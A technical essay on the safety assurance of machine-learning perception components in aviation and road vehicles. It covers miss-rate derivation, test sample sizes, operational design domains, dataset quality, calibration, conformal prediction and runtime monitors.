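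In a 2024 paper, Dmitriev and colleagues arrived at a per-image miss rate of 0.19, with 5 detections required. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification, though they acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise. In Pai's formula, their values give about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the target. This equals the allocation before halving, which may be a coincidence. Two teams of specialists thus got per-image limits that differ by almost a factor of two for the same aircraft and sign.

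A derived number can also lead to a wrong verdict when someone uses it as a test. Pai adds a requirement that the share of misses in a run of 12 images must not exceed 0.187, which is the mean share plus one standard deviation. Three misses in a run exceed this limit. Under the binomial model, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 has three or more misses in about 11 per cent of runs, yet the component still confirms the sign in nearly all of those runs. An assessor who applied the limit to every run would reject a component that meets its target.

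### How many images the test needs

The miss rate on a test set is only an estimate of the miss rate in service. The generalisation error is the average error over all the inputs the model could receive, weighted by how often each occurs. If every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0, it equals the failure probability defined above. The difference between the generalisation error and the error on the training data is the generalisation gap. Nobody can calculate the generalisation error exactly, because nobody knows the full distribution of images. Pai therefore sets a limit of 0.124 for the generalisation error and 0.1 for the miss rate measured in the test.

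The test set has to be large enough for the difference between these limits to absorb the effects of chance. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to stray from the true value. For n samples and a tolerance ε, it states that

P(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²).

The developer chooses an acceptable value δ for this probability, sets the right-hand side equal to it and solves for n:

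n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The difference between 0.124 and 0.1 is 0.024. Pai halves it as a safety margin, which gives ε = 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001. The required sample size is ln(2,000) / 0.000288, or about 26,400. If the network misses the sign in exactly 10 per cent of these samples, the developer can be 99.9 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.112. In the binomial formula, a rate of 0.112 corresponds to about one missed sign in 10,000, half of what the target allows.

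Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors between 0 and 1, and this generality makes the required sample larger. Pai notes that the normal approximation to the binomial would give a smaller sample size. With the same tolerance and confidence and a miss rate near 0.1, it gives about 6,800. The choice of δ is harder to defend. Pai matches its order of magnitude to that of the safety objective, but there is no obvious reason why the two should be similar, since δ is the chance that a test misleads the developer and the objective concerns the chance that an aircraft misses a sign.

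All these sample sizes apply only to independent images drawn from the conditions of use. A team could collect 12 images from each of 2,200 approaches and have 26,400 images, enough to satisfy the formula, but images from the same approach are not independent. If they nearly always give the same result, the team effectively has about 2,200 samples.

### If the images fail together

The binomial formula has the same problem, and Pai admits that the 12 images are not independent. They show one sign over about 1.2 seconds, in the same light and from nearly the same angle. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. The network has no memory of earlier images, so it tends to repeat its error when the input hardly changes.

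If all 12 images succeed or fail together, the extra attempts do not help. A network with a per-image miss rate of 0.1 then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target, even though it meets the per-image requirement. In the theoretical worst case, the network's errors always come in groups of seven, just enough to lose a sign, and it misses about 17 per cent of signs.

A small group of unreadable signs is a more realistic danger. Suppose the network misses 10 per cent of images at random, and also fails on every image of one sign in 1,000, perhaps because the paint has faded. These signs raise the per-image miss rate from 0.1 to 0.1009, which is far too small a change to detect in a test with a tolerance of 0.012. But they raise the share of missed signs from 5 to 105 in 100,000, more than five times the target.

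Butler and Finelli describe the general problem with an identity. For any two failures A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A) · P(B)].

The product is the probability of both events if they were independent, and the bracket is the contribution of correlation. Butler and Finelli applied this to several versions of a program running side by side, but it also holds for images of one sign. A test that counts misses per image measures P(A) and P(B) but not the bracket.

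Pai replies that the binomial model is for specifying the component, not for verifying it. Developers can use the formula to choose their numbers without believing that misses are independent. They must then verify the finished component on realistic, correlated image sequences against all ten requirements in the paper, including the limit of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect detection and constant failure. On this view, requirements derived from random errors describe the worst tolerable behaviour, and any component that meets them also meets the target.

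The reply justifies the formula as a design tool. Engineers often choose dimensions with a simplified model and then test the real thing, and a per-image miss rate of 0.1 is a sensible aim for the people who train the network. A component that meets all ten requirements also meets the target, but only because the target is one of the ten. The per-image limit guarantees very little by itself. The network in the faded-signs example could pass a test of this limit and still miss five times as many signs as the target allows. The limit is also not necessary for meeting the target. A network that missed exactly every fifth image would have a miss rate of 0.2, but it would never miss more than three images in a run of 12, so the component would confirm every sign. An assessor can accept a recall of 0.9 as a design goal but should not treat it as evidence that the system meets its safety objective.

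### Testing whole approaches

That evidence has to come from counting missed signs. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, give the formula for a test without any failures. A component that misses exactly 2 signs in 10,000 gets through n independent approaches without a miss with probability 0.9998ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the component is better than this, the developer needs that probability to be no more than 0.05. This requires

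n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9998), or about 15,000 approaches.

This test counts missed signs directly, which is what matters for safety, and it makes no assumption about how the 12 images within an approach are related. It needs about 30 per cent more approaches than a rigorous per-image test. If each approach supplies only one independent image, Pai's sample of 26,400 images takes 26,400 approaches, while counting missed signs at the same 99.9 per cent confidence would take about 34,500.

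The test is hard to pass, however. A component with a true miss rate of 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the target rate, has only a 47 per cent chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a miss. A developer who wants to allow for one miss has to plan about 23,700 approaches from the start. Adding approaches after a miss and then applying the original formula would overstate the confidence.

With two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches take 7,500 flights. Ten aircraft each making four flights a day could record them in about six months, with the detector running but not connected to the cockpit. The approaches also have to be independent, which is difficult when aircraft keep returning to the same airports. Dmitriev and colleagues (2023) used flight simulators to produce images and specified three American airports for their datasets. A simulator can render any number of approaches to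 the signs at those airports, but if the network cannot read a type of sign that all three lack, more approaches there will not reveal the problem.

### What the requirement leaves out

Pai's requirements cover only situations in which a No Entry sign is present. Pai leaves false alarms for future work and concedes that this makes the present numbers too optimistic. Suppose the network, again at random, reports a sign in one out of ten images that contain none. The probability of six or more false reports in a run of 12 images is then about 5 in 10,000. An aircraft that taxis for ten minutes goes through roughly 500 such runs, so the crew would get a false alert on about one taxi in four. Pilots would soon stop trusting the system. Requiring 5 detections instead of 6 would cut missed signs by a factor of 15 but make false alerts eight times as common. Engineers therefore need to set a limit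 on false alerts before they can choose the confirmation rule.

The network in the example also detects only one kind of sign, and Pai assumes that nothing else in view resembles it. Real airports have many kinds, and a network that distinguishes them can find a sign but assign it to the wrong class. Pai suggests replacing the binomial distribution with a multinomial one, which can handle more than two outcomes per image.

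The calculation also leaves out robustness. Pai assumes that the camera works normally, that no data are corrupted in transmission and that pre-processing adds nothing harmful to the images. Failures on disturbed inputs would count toward the same error budget, and Pai proposes reserving a share of it for them. Until that share is set, a recall of 0.9 on clean images, which is a miss rate of 0.1, leaves little margin for disturbances such as rain on the lens, because the maximum allowed miss rate is 0.124.

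### How low a failure rate testing can show

The braking system's target is easy to meet by aviation standards. If the system encounters two signs per four-hour flight and misses each with a probability of 2 in 10,000, it will miss one sign every 10,000 flight hours on average. Butler and Finelli would class this as moderate reliability, which covers failure rates as low as one in ten million hours. They call anything better "ultrareliability" and argue that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate it.

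Their example is a system that must have a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a single unit on test would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a sound estimate.

Butler and Finelli also examine two ways of reaching such figures with less testing. One is to keep finding and fixing faults and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program in their data, finding just the last fault before the target would take about 340,000 years. The other is to run several separately written versions of a program and assume they fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two fail at once every 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint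 failures. Assuming independence would then give a system failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, when the true rate is over 300 times higher.

Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Far more versions failed on the same inputs than independence would predict, so it is unsafe to assume that versions fail independently. A developer who adds a second network to check the first faces the same difficulty in claiming credit for it.

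The same limit applies to road vehicles. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner, but most of its miles would come after the cars had gone on sale. Testing is manageable for injuries and crashes, which are more frequent. Kalra and Paddock find that a few million miles could be enough, provided that the cars perform perfectly over that distance.

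Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that science can justify only fairly modest claims about software. Even so, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore expects that standards will not require quantification, because it isn't possible in every case, and warns that developers who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. The braking system seems to offer such a chance, since testing 15,000 approaches is feasible and conventional software standards would not require it.

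## Specifying the operating conditions and the data

A test over 15,000 approaches is of little use if the aircraft later flies different kinds of approaches. Developers therefore have to write down the operational design domain, including how often each operating condition occurs, before they collect any images. For conventional software, this description would mostly guide testing, but for a learned component it also determines what belongs in the training set, and therefore what the component can learn.

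### Writing the domain down

EASA asks for a description of the "operational domain" for the whole system and a more detailed "operational design domain" for the machine-learning component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, so a supplier to both industries should check which meaning a customer intends.

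The component needs its own description because its model receives only pixels. The description of a car may include rain, but for the pedestrian detector, the team has to describe rain as drops on the lens, weaker contrast and headlights reflected in wet asphalt. Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, call their approach data-centric and contrast it with starting from driving scenarios, as developers of self-driving cars do.

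Werner and colleagues require both the range and the distribution of each parameter. A simple table for the pedestrian detector could look like this (the values are invented):

| Dimension | Inside the domain, with expected share | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear 45%, overcast 35%, rain up to 10 mm per hour 14%, fog with at least 100 m visibility 4%, snow with at least 500 m visibility 2% | Heavier rain, denser fog or snow |
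| Time of day | Day 70%, dusk or dawn 10%, night 20% | None |
| Road type | Residential street 30%, high street 25%, dual carriageway 20%, country road 25% | Motorways, tunnels |
| Speed | Below 20 km/h 25%, 20 to 40 km/h 40%, 40 to 60 km/h 35% | Above 60 km/h |

The operating domain's boundaries need units, because otherwise two people may disagree about whether an image falls inside the domain. Excluding a condition protects people only if the car can detect that it has left the domain. Speed is easy to check, but checking a visibility limit requires a sensor or software that estimates visibility.

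The share of each condition should be measured over encounters with pedestrians, not hours of driving, because the failure probability depends on how often each kind of image reaches the detector. The team also cannot work out how common a combination of conditions is from their separate shares, because fog, for example, is more common at dawn than in the afternoon. It therefore needs joint figures, at least for combinations it suspects are dangerous.

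Each row then becomes a requirement on the dataset. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that drives at all hours, for which developers should gather data at all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and under urban street lighting. Other requirements exclude data. If a component reads X-ray images in British hospitals, its training images should represent those from the machine types used there, because other machines may leave different artefacts. A developer who trains on whatever images are at hand is still specifying the component, but without knowing what the specification is.

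A team that already has recordings may prefer to derive the operating domain from them, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) does. The team then has to guard against circularity, because a domain defined from the existing images will always look well covered by them.

### Counting combinations

The table contains 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 180 combinations. Three more dimensions with three values each, such as clothing, body height and how much of the person is hidden, would raise the number to 4,860. Software testers faced with such numbers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of one dimension occurs at least once with every value of each other dimension. The table has far fewer pairs:

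15 (weather and time) + 20 (weather and road) + 15 (weather and speed) + 12 (time and road) + 9 (time and speed) + 12 (road and speed) = 83.

Each test has one weather and one road type, so covering the 20 pairs of weather and road takes at least 20 tests. Twenty tests are also enough to cover all 83 pairs. Suppose the weathers are numbered w from 0 to 4 and the roads r from 0 to 3. The test for weather w and road r then uses time of day number (w + r) mod 3 and speed band number (w + 2r) mod 3, where "mod 3" is the remainder after division by 3.

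In these 20 tests, however, each pair of weather and road occurs at only one time of day, so the tests cover 20 of the 60 combinations of weather, road and time. If the detector fails only in fog on country roads at night, there is a two-in-three chance that the tests will not include that combination. Such a failure is plausible, because headlights shining into fog on an unlit road produce a white glare that is absent in daylight.

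Pairwise coverage also ignores variation within a value, such as a low sun, which the table counts as "day". A single success in a combination is little evidence of a low miss rate there, since estimating a rate takes samples of the size calculated earlier. Pairwise coverage is useful for finding gaps in a dataset or planning expensive trials on a test track, but it cannot support a claim about how often the detector fails.

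### Coverage and realistic proportions

The simplest measure of a dataset is the share of the 180 combinations that contain enough data. The team should decide beforehand how much is enough and count separate drives rather than images, because one drive can supply thousands of nearly identical images. It should also report what share of expected encounters the covered combinations account for, because the first measure treats a missing combination the same whether it makes up a tenth of all encounters or hardly ever occurs.

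A second measure compares proportions. Let pᵢ be the expected share of condition i and qᵢ its share in the dataset. The total variation distance is

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

D is 0 if the proportions match and 1 if the two have no condition in common. Suppose a dataset has the weather shares in the table, except that clear-weather images have replaced all the foggy ones. D is only 0.04, which looks like a close match, although the dataset contains no fog. An assessor therefore needs both measures.

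EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, gives the agency's definitions, under which a dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in operation. The two goals conflict because a representative dataset contains few examples of rare conditions. If the dimensions in the table were independent, fog at dusk on a country road at 40 to 60 km/h would make up 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.35, or 0.00035, of encounters, and a perfectly representative set of 26,400 images would contain about nine of them.

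A team can collect extra images of rare conditions and then weight the results by how often it expects each condition in use. Suppose half the test images show fog, the expected share is 4 per cent, and the detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in fog and 1 per cent otherwise. The raw miss rate is 5.5 per cent, while the weighted rate is 0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 1, or about 1.4 per cent. The weighted rate is the correct average over all use, but it does not show the poor result in fog. Weighting also cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the test set.

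### Checking the labels

If 2 per cent of the boxes in a test set surround posts or shadows, even a perfect detector will seem to miss 2 per cent of pedestrians. If the annotators overlook a pedestrian and the detector does too, the test does not count a miss, so the detector seems better than it is. To estimate the label error rate, the team has an expert relabel a random sample without seeing the first labels, then settles the differences. Even a low error rate can be too high for a strict target. For example, the aircraft braking component is allowed to miss 2 signs in 10,000. If one sign label in 1,000 is wrong, labelling errors outnumber the permitted misses by five to one.

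Agreement between annotators is easier to measure but also easier to misread. Suppose two people each examine 1,000 image patches and mark 50 as containing a pedestrian, and 30 of these are the same patches. They agree on 960 patches, or 96 per cent. But most patches are empty, and two people who each marked 50 at random would agree on about 90.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement pₒ and chance agreement pₑ, it is

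κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A middling value like this one may result from careless work or from instructions that don't specify whether to count a person half hidden by a van. A high value does not prove that the labels are right, because both annotators may miss the same dark figure.

Software can search for labels that may be wrong, but people have to check its findings. EASA's contractors ran the tool Cleanlab on photographs of aircraft damage. It flagged three cases in which the model's confident prediction differed from the label. In all three, the label was better than the prediction, and the model had missed some damage.

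### Splitting video by drive

Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training. The test then partly measures memorisation, and the score is too high. Video makes this especially likely. The aircraft camera in the earlier example takes 12 images of a sign in 1.2 seconds. A program might assign each image at random, with an 80 per cent chance of training and a 20 per cent chance of testing. For a test image from the middle of the run, the probability that at least one immediate neighbour is in the training set is then 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. In that case, the network has already trained on a nearly identical image of the same sign in the same light.

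The team therefore has to assign whole drives or scenes to one set or the other. If two drives pass the same sign on different days, the team should separate the data by airport or town instead. It should also split the data before producing altered copies of any image. The team can check for leakage by searching for near-duplicates across the sets and by comparing the score under a random split with the score under a split by drive. A much lower score under the split by drive suggests that much of the random-split score came from memorization.

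Splitting by drive leaves fewer independent units to divide between training and testing. If all the snow in a dataset comes from one drive, the team can use that drive for training or testing but not both. To have snow in both sets, the team needs another snowy drive, because splitting the first one more finely would bring back the leakage.

### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned MLEAP from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Over two years they reviewed more than 80 publications on data completeness and representativeness and tested a selection of methods. Their aviation examples were a system for detecting aircraft damage with a target accuracy of 95 per cent, a system for transcribing air traffic control speech that is allowed to get 10 per cent of words wrong, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones in which a neural network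 is meant to reproduce large tables.

The damage data included 3,659 training, 1,044 validation and 522 test images for dents, but only 28, 6 and 3 for lightning strikes. Three test images are too few to show that the accuracy target has been met. By the formula for a test without failures, showing 95 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 independent images without an error. Neuron coverage, which records which units of a network respond strongly to a dataset, nevertheless gave some indication that the data were representative. At best, this suggests that the three small lightning-strike sets resemble one another. Another method, which reduced each image to two numbers and plotted them, showed the lightning strikes thinly scattered over a large area.

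A third method measured entropy, the amount of information in an image. The contractors found averages near 7 bits and concluded that the images were simple, because the theoretical limits they had calculated from the number of pixels were about 19.6 and 23.9 bits. The largest values were close to 8 bits. This suggests they had calculated entropy from the usual 256 brightness levels, for which the limit is log₂ 256, or 8 bits. If so, the images' entropy was close to the maximum and the conclusion should be reversed.

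Whether the speech data count as representative depends heavily on the reference figures. Women spoke 25 per cent of the samples but make up 4.9 per cent of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide, so the contractors rated the representation as inadequate. Among pilots, the women's share was 5.6 per cent, close to the reference of about 5 per cent. The excess came from the controllers' samples, half of which were spoken by women, against a reference of 20 per cent. The extra recordings of women may well do no harm. Although women were over-represented overall, a search for thinly covered pairs of attributes in the project's speech data found the largest gaps for women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents.

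For ACAS Xu, the contractors sorted about 94 million table entries by distance to the other aircraft. Nearly 95 per cent fell into their "safe" class, beyond 2,000 feet, and none fell between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. They attributed this distribution to their choice of classes. They also considered an intruder speed of zero unrepresentative because it is below stalling speed, although a helicopter or drone can hover. They stress that their verdicts demonstrate a method and do not establish the quality of the datasets.

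None of the methods measured completeness or representativeness separately from other influences, and all needed expert interpretation. The contractors recommend combining several methods, some before training and some after it, and say that assessing a dataset in absolute terms is an open challenge. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice about the final report, says that the findings will support the agency's rulemaking. An applicant should therefore expect questions about data but cannot answer them with a single completeness score. The applicant can answer more convincingly by listing the methods, giving the reason for each, and showing that experts in the field set the classes and thresholds before looking at the data.

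### Filling gaps with artificial images

The lightning strikes also show what artificial data can do for a rare condition. EASA's contractors analysed a dataset that added 20 altered copies of each original strike. In the plot, the scattered points became a fairly even band, which they read as better completeness. But the typical entropy hardly changed, so they concluded that the copies spread the existing information around without making the images more complex. Adding five copies of each dent changed the pattern of the original data so much that they suspected the dataset had become less representative.

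These plots cannot show whether a detector would find more real lightning strikes. Twenty altered copies of one strike still show the same damage to the same aircraft. Rendered images can show objects and scenes that nobody has photographed, but a detector may learn visual features specific to the renderer. The partners in the Safe AI Engineering project use both real and synthetic data for their pedestrian detector and will continue until February 2028, according to Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute in the project. A team should use rendered images only for training, and test on real images, until it has shown that its detector makes similar errors on real and rendered images of the same conditions.

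### Conditions nobody named

*MLEAP*, the summary of the same project by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, reports a large gap between the performance developers expect from experimental evaluation and the performance they get in real applications. When a detector with high test scores does badly in the field, the conditions in which it fails help to identify the cause. Failures in well-covered conditions suggest leakage, wrong labels or unrealistic proportions, while failures concentrated in one combination of conditions suggest an empty cell in the dataset. If a failure fits nowhere in the table, such as one involving a pedestrian carrying a mattress, the description of the domain is at fault.

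This last kind of failure leads to a fundamental objection. Streets and airports are open environments, and nobody can list everything that may turn up in them, so even a table with every cell filled is complete only for what is listed in its rows.

One response is to restrict the system's use. The contractors also examined a weeding machine's dataset, which contained 4 of the 281 weed species in a European survey, and suggested limiting the machine to plants that the data represent sufficiently. This makes the claim more accurate, but the other species still grow in the field, and the machine must leave unfamiliar plants alone. The restriction therefore works only with a second response, which is to monitor whether the system is within its specified conditions. A runtime monitor can check speed or visibility against the table. For conditions that are not in the table, it has to recognise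 unfamiliar images, and developers can test this only on examples they have thought of.

The third reply is to estimate how much is still unseen, using a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a team has observed N independent cases, and N₁ kinds of case have occurred exactly once, the probability that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly N₁/N. Suppose engineers examine 10,000 approaches to No Entry signs and note anything unusual, such as a sticker or a leaning post, and 30 kinds of oddity occur exactly once. About 30 in 10,000 future approaches will involve something new. If the component missed a tenth of those signs, that would add up to about 3 misses in 10,000 approaches, which exceeds its limit of 2.

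The estimate depends on how finely the engineers classify unusual cases, and it assumes that the world stays as it was during the observations. It also does not identify the missing conditions. It still partly answers the objection, because the team can quantify what its table leaves out and compare the result with the safety objective.

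## Designing the system so that a wrong prediction does little harm

Unlisted conditions will still occur even if designers estimate how often they do, so some wrong outputs will get through. The damage these outputs do depends on the system around the model. Designers can limit what the model can do, bias it towards the less dangerous error, add a monitor with a fallback, or add a second channel. Each option adds expense or reduces performance or availability (the share of the time the system is ready for use), so the right choice depends on the hazard.

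### Giving the model less to do

The surest option is to keep machine learning out of the function that prevents the accident. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on military jets predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't respond, the system takes control, levels the wings and pulls up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and that the complex behaviour it supervises comes from a human. A learned autopilot could in principle replace the pilot under the same protection.

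Leaving machine learning out of a protective function is worth the drawbacks wherever a conventional method works well enough. The network in ACAS Xu, for example, only approximates existing tables, so a drone with enough memory could use the tables themselves. But no known conventional method is comparable to machine learning at finding pedestrians in images.

A simpler model is a good choice when the inputs are a few named quantities, such as speed, slope and tyre pressure. Engineers can then review the whole model, often with little loss of accuracy. The model has to be small as well as readable in form. Kees and colleagues note that every neural network can be rewritten as a decision tree, but the tree is so large that it is still a black box.

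If the model has to stay large, designers can limit what its output may command. Suppose the camera-based detector in a car travelling at 50 km/h may command only gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, until a radar confirms the obstacle. If the radar takes half a second to rule out a false detection, the car slows by only about 5 km/h, which gives a lorry behind it a good chance to react. If there is a real pedestrian and the radar takes the same time to confirm it, the car stops about 4 metres later than with immediate full braking at 8 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h the extra distance is about 2.4 metres. The limit is therefore easiest to justify at low speeds, or where false detections are common and the radar is quick.

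### Filtering commands

A more flexible limit takes effect only near danger. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe such a filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The software repeatedly simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It calculates h, the margin left at the tightest point of that manoeuvre, and blends two commands:

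command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · fallback command, where λ = e^(−β · max(0, h)).

When the aircraft is far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. When no margin is left, λ is 1 and the aircraft flies the fallback manoeuvre. The constant β determines how early the software starts to intervene.

In September 2024 the software completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to leave that band. In another, the pilot demanded far more than the permitted 4 g. The software capped the command at 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. Any overshoot is impossible in the simplified flight model on which the guarantee is based. A designer who relies on such a proof should therefore leave a margin for the difference between the model and the real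 aircraft.

A human flew all the tests, so they are not evidence about a learned controller. The filter also relies on instruments to measure the aircraft's state. It could restrain a learned controller that steers badly, but it could not help a car that has no information about a pedestrian except from the detector that missed her. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, identifies this lack of ground truth during operation as the main limit on runtime monitoring.

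### Leaning towards the less dangerous error

A safety reserve accepts more errors of the harmless kind in return for fewer of the dangerous kind. The simplest one is a conservative threshold. If the detector gives a probability p that a pedestrian is ahead, braking is the better choice when

p > C_ghost / (C_ghost + C_miss),

where C_ghost is the harm from braking for nothing and C_miss the harm from failing to brake. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the car should brake at any probability above 1 per cent. With a lorry close behind, the ratio might be only 4 to 1, and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The ratio is a judgement about harm, so it belongs in the hazard analysis, where an assessor can challenge it.

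Developers can also build the preference into the training, as Kees and colleagues suggest for estimates of the distance to another vehicle. Let the loss be a for every metre by which the estimate is too far and b for every metre by which it is too near. The expected loss is lowest when

P(estimate is too far) = b / (a + b).

If a = 9 and b = 1, the model learns to overestimate the distance in only 10 per cent of cases. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres, its estimates become about 2.6 metres shorter. At 50 km/h, the car then starts to brake almost a fifth of a second earlier.

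Braking earlier does little harm if it is only a nuisance, but the asymmetric loss is a poor choice if it also makes the car stop for vehicles that pose no danger. The 10 per cent figure holds only if the model has learned the task well and the new data resemble the training data. A developer should compare the result with the simpler method of training the model normally and subtracting a fixed margin from its output. The asymmetric loss is worth the extra work if the uncertainty varies a lot from image to image, because the model can then learn a large margin for a distant car in fog and a small one for a near car in sunlight.

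### Calibration

The braking threshold makes sense only if the detector's scores are probabilities, but a network's raw scores are often too high. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so 90 per cent of the boxes scored 0.9 should contain a pedestrian. To measure this, developers sort detections from a separate dataset into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct detections. The expected calibration error is the average size of these differences, weighted by the number of detections in each bin.

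Suppose 800 boxes have an average score of 0.95 and 90 per cent of them are correct, while another 200 have an average score of 0.6 and 70 per cent are correct. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Developers can often reduce this error without retraining, for instance by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant fitted on separate data.

A low calibration error can mislead in two ways. A model that gives every box the same score, equal to its overall share of correct boxes, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not separate correct boxes from incorrect ones. More seriously for a pedestrian detector, calibration error is calculated only from the boxes the detector produces. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no score, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still have a high miss rate.

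Calibration also tends to fail when conditions change, which is when a system most needs it. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues for the finding that uncertainty estimates get worse under distribution shift.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the errors on a separate calibration set into a margin with a guarantee. For the distance to a pedestrian, it works as follows:

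1. The team collects n cases that it has not used in training and calculates for each one how far the model overestimated the distance.
2. It chooses an acceptable probability of error, α, and sorts the n overestimates from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the overestimate at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.
4. In use, the system subtracts this margin from every distance the model gives.

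With 999 cases and α = 0.01, the margin is the 990th smallest overestimate. If the margin is 3.2 metres, the system treats a pedestrian estimated to be 20 metres away as if they were 16.8 metres away. The probability that the pedestrian is nearer than that is at most 1 per cent.

If the new case is of the same kind as the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked by size, so it has a 1 per cent chance of being among the ten largest. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed, but a poor model gets a larger margin.

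The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent cases from the same conditions satisfy this assumption. It fails under distribution shift, or if the calibration cases are neighbouring video images from a few drives. The 1 per cent error rate is an average over all conditions. If fog makes up 4 per cent of encounters, the error rate could be 13 per cent in fog and 0.5 per cent elsewhere without breaking the guarantee. A team that needs the guarantee in fog has to calibrate separately on foggy cases, and must have enough of them. Like calibration, this margin applies only to pedestrians the detector has found.

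### How many alarms are true

Thresholds and margins adjust the model's output, whereas a runtime monitor can reject it. Suppose that 1 per cent of a detector's outputs are wrong, and that a monitor flags 90 per cent of the wrong outputs and 2 per cent of the correct ones. In 10,000 outputs:

- 100 are wrong, of which the monitor flags 90 and misses 10;
- 9,900 are correct, of which the monitor flags 198.

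The share of undetected errors falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but only 90 of the 288 alarms, or about 31 per cent, are true. At ten images a second, the system would raise an alarm every three and a half seconds on average.

The fewer errors the detector makes, the smaller the share of the monitor's alarms that are true. If 0.1 per cent of outputs are wrong, the same monitor gives 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so about 4 per cent of alarms are true. Whether this is acceptable depends on the fallback. A car can slow down slightly for each false alarm, but it cannot brake hard for each one. If the system hands control to a person at each alarm, that person will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

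### What recent monitors detect

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors by what they check. A domain monitor compares measured conditions with the operational design domain. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs that differ from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's internal values or outputs for signs of an error.

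They tested one of each on a runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The out-of-distribution monitor checked brightness, saturation, edges and entropy. The third monitor compared values from a late layer of the network with those typical of correct detections. The detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images by a strict standard for the position of the box. In the table, the share of all images rejected is the sum of each monitor's correct and false rejections, as Dario and colleagues report them. The other two columns come from dividing their figures:

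| Monitor | Errors it rejected | Share of all images it rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 23% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together reject about half of the errors. However, a monitor that rejected the same share of images at random, 40.8 per cent, would also have rejected about 40.8 per cent of the errors. The images that passed all three monitors were therefore only slightly safer than the unfiltered ones. The domain monitor can justifiably reject images that the detector gets right, since the system should not be operating outside its domain. The out-of-distribution monitor was deliberately simple.

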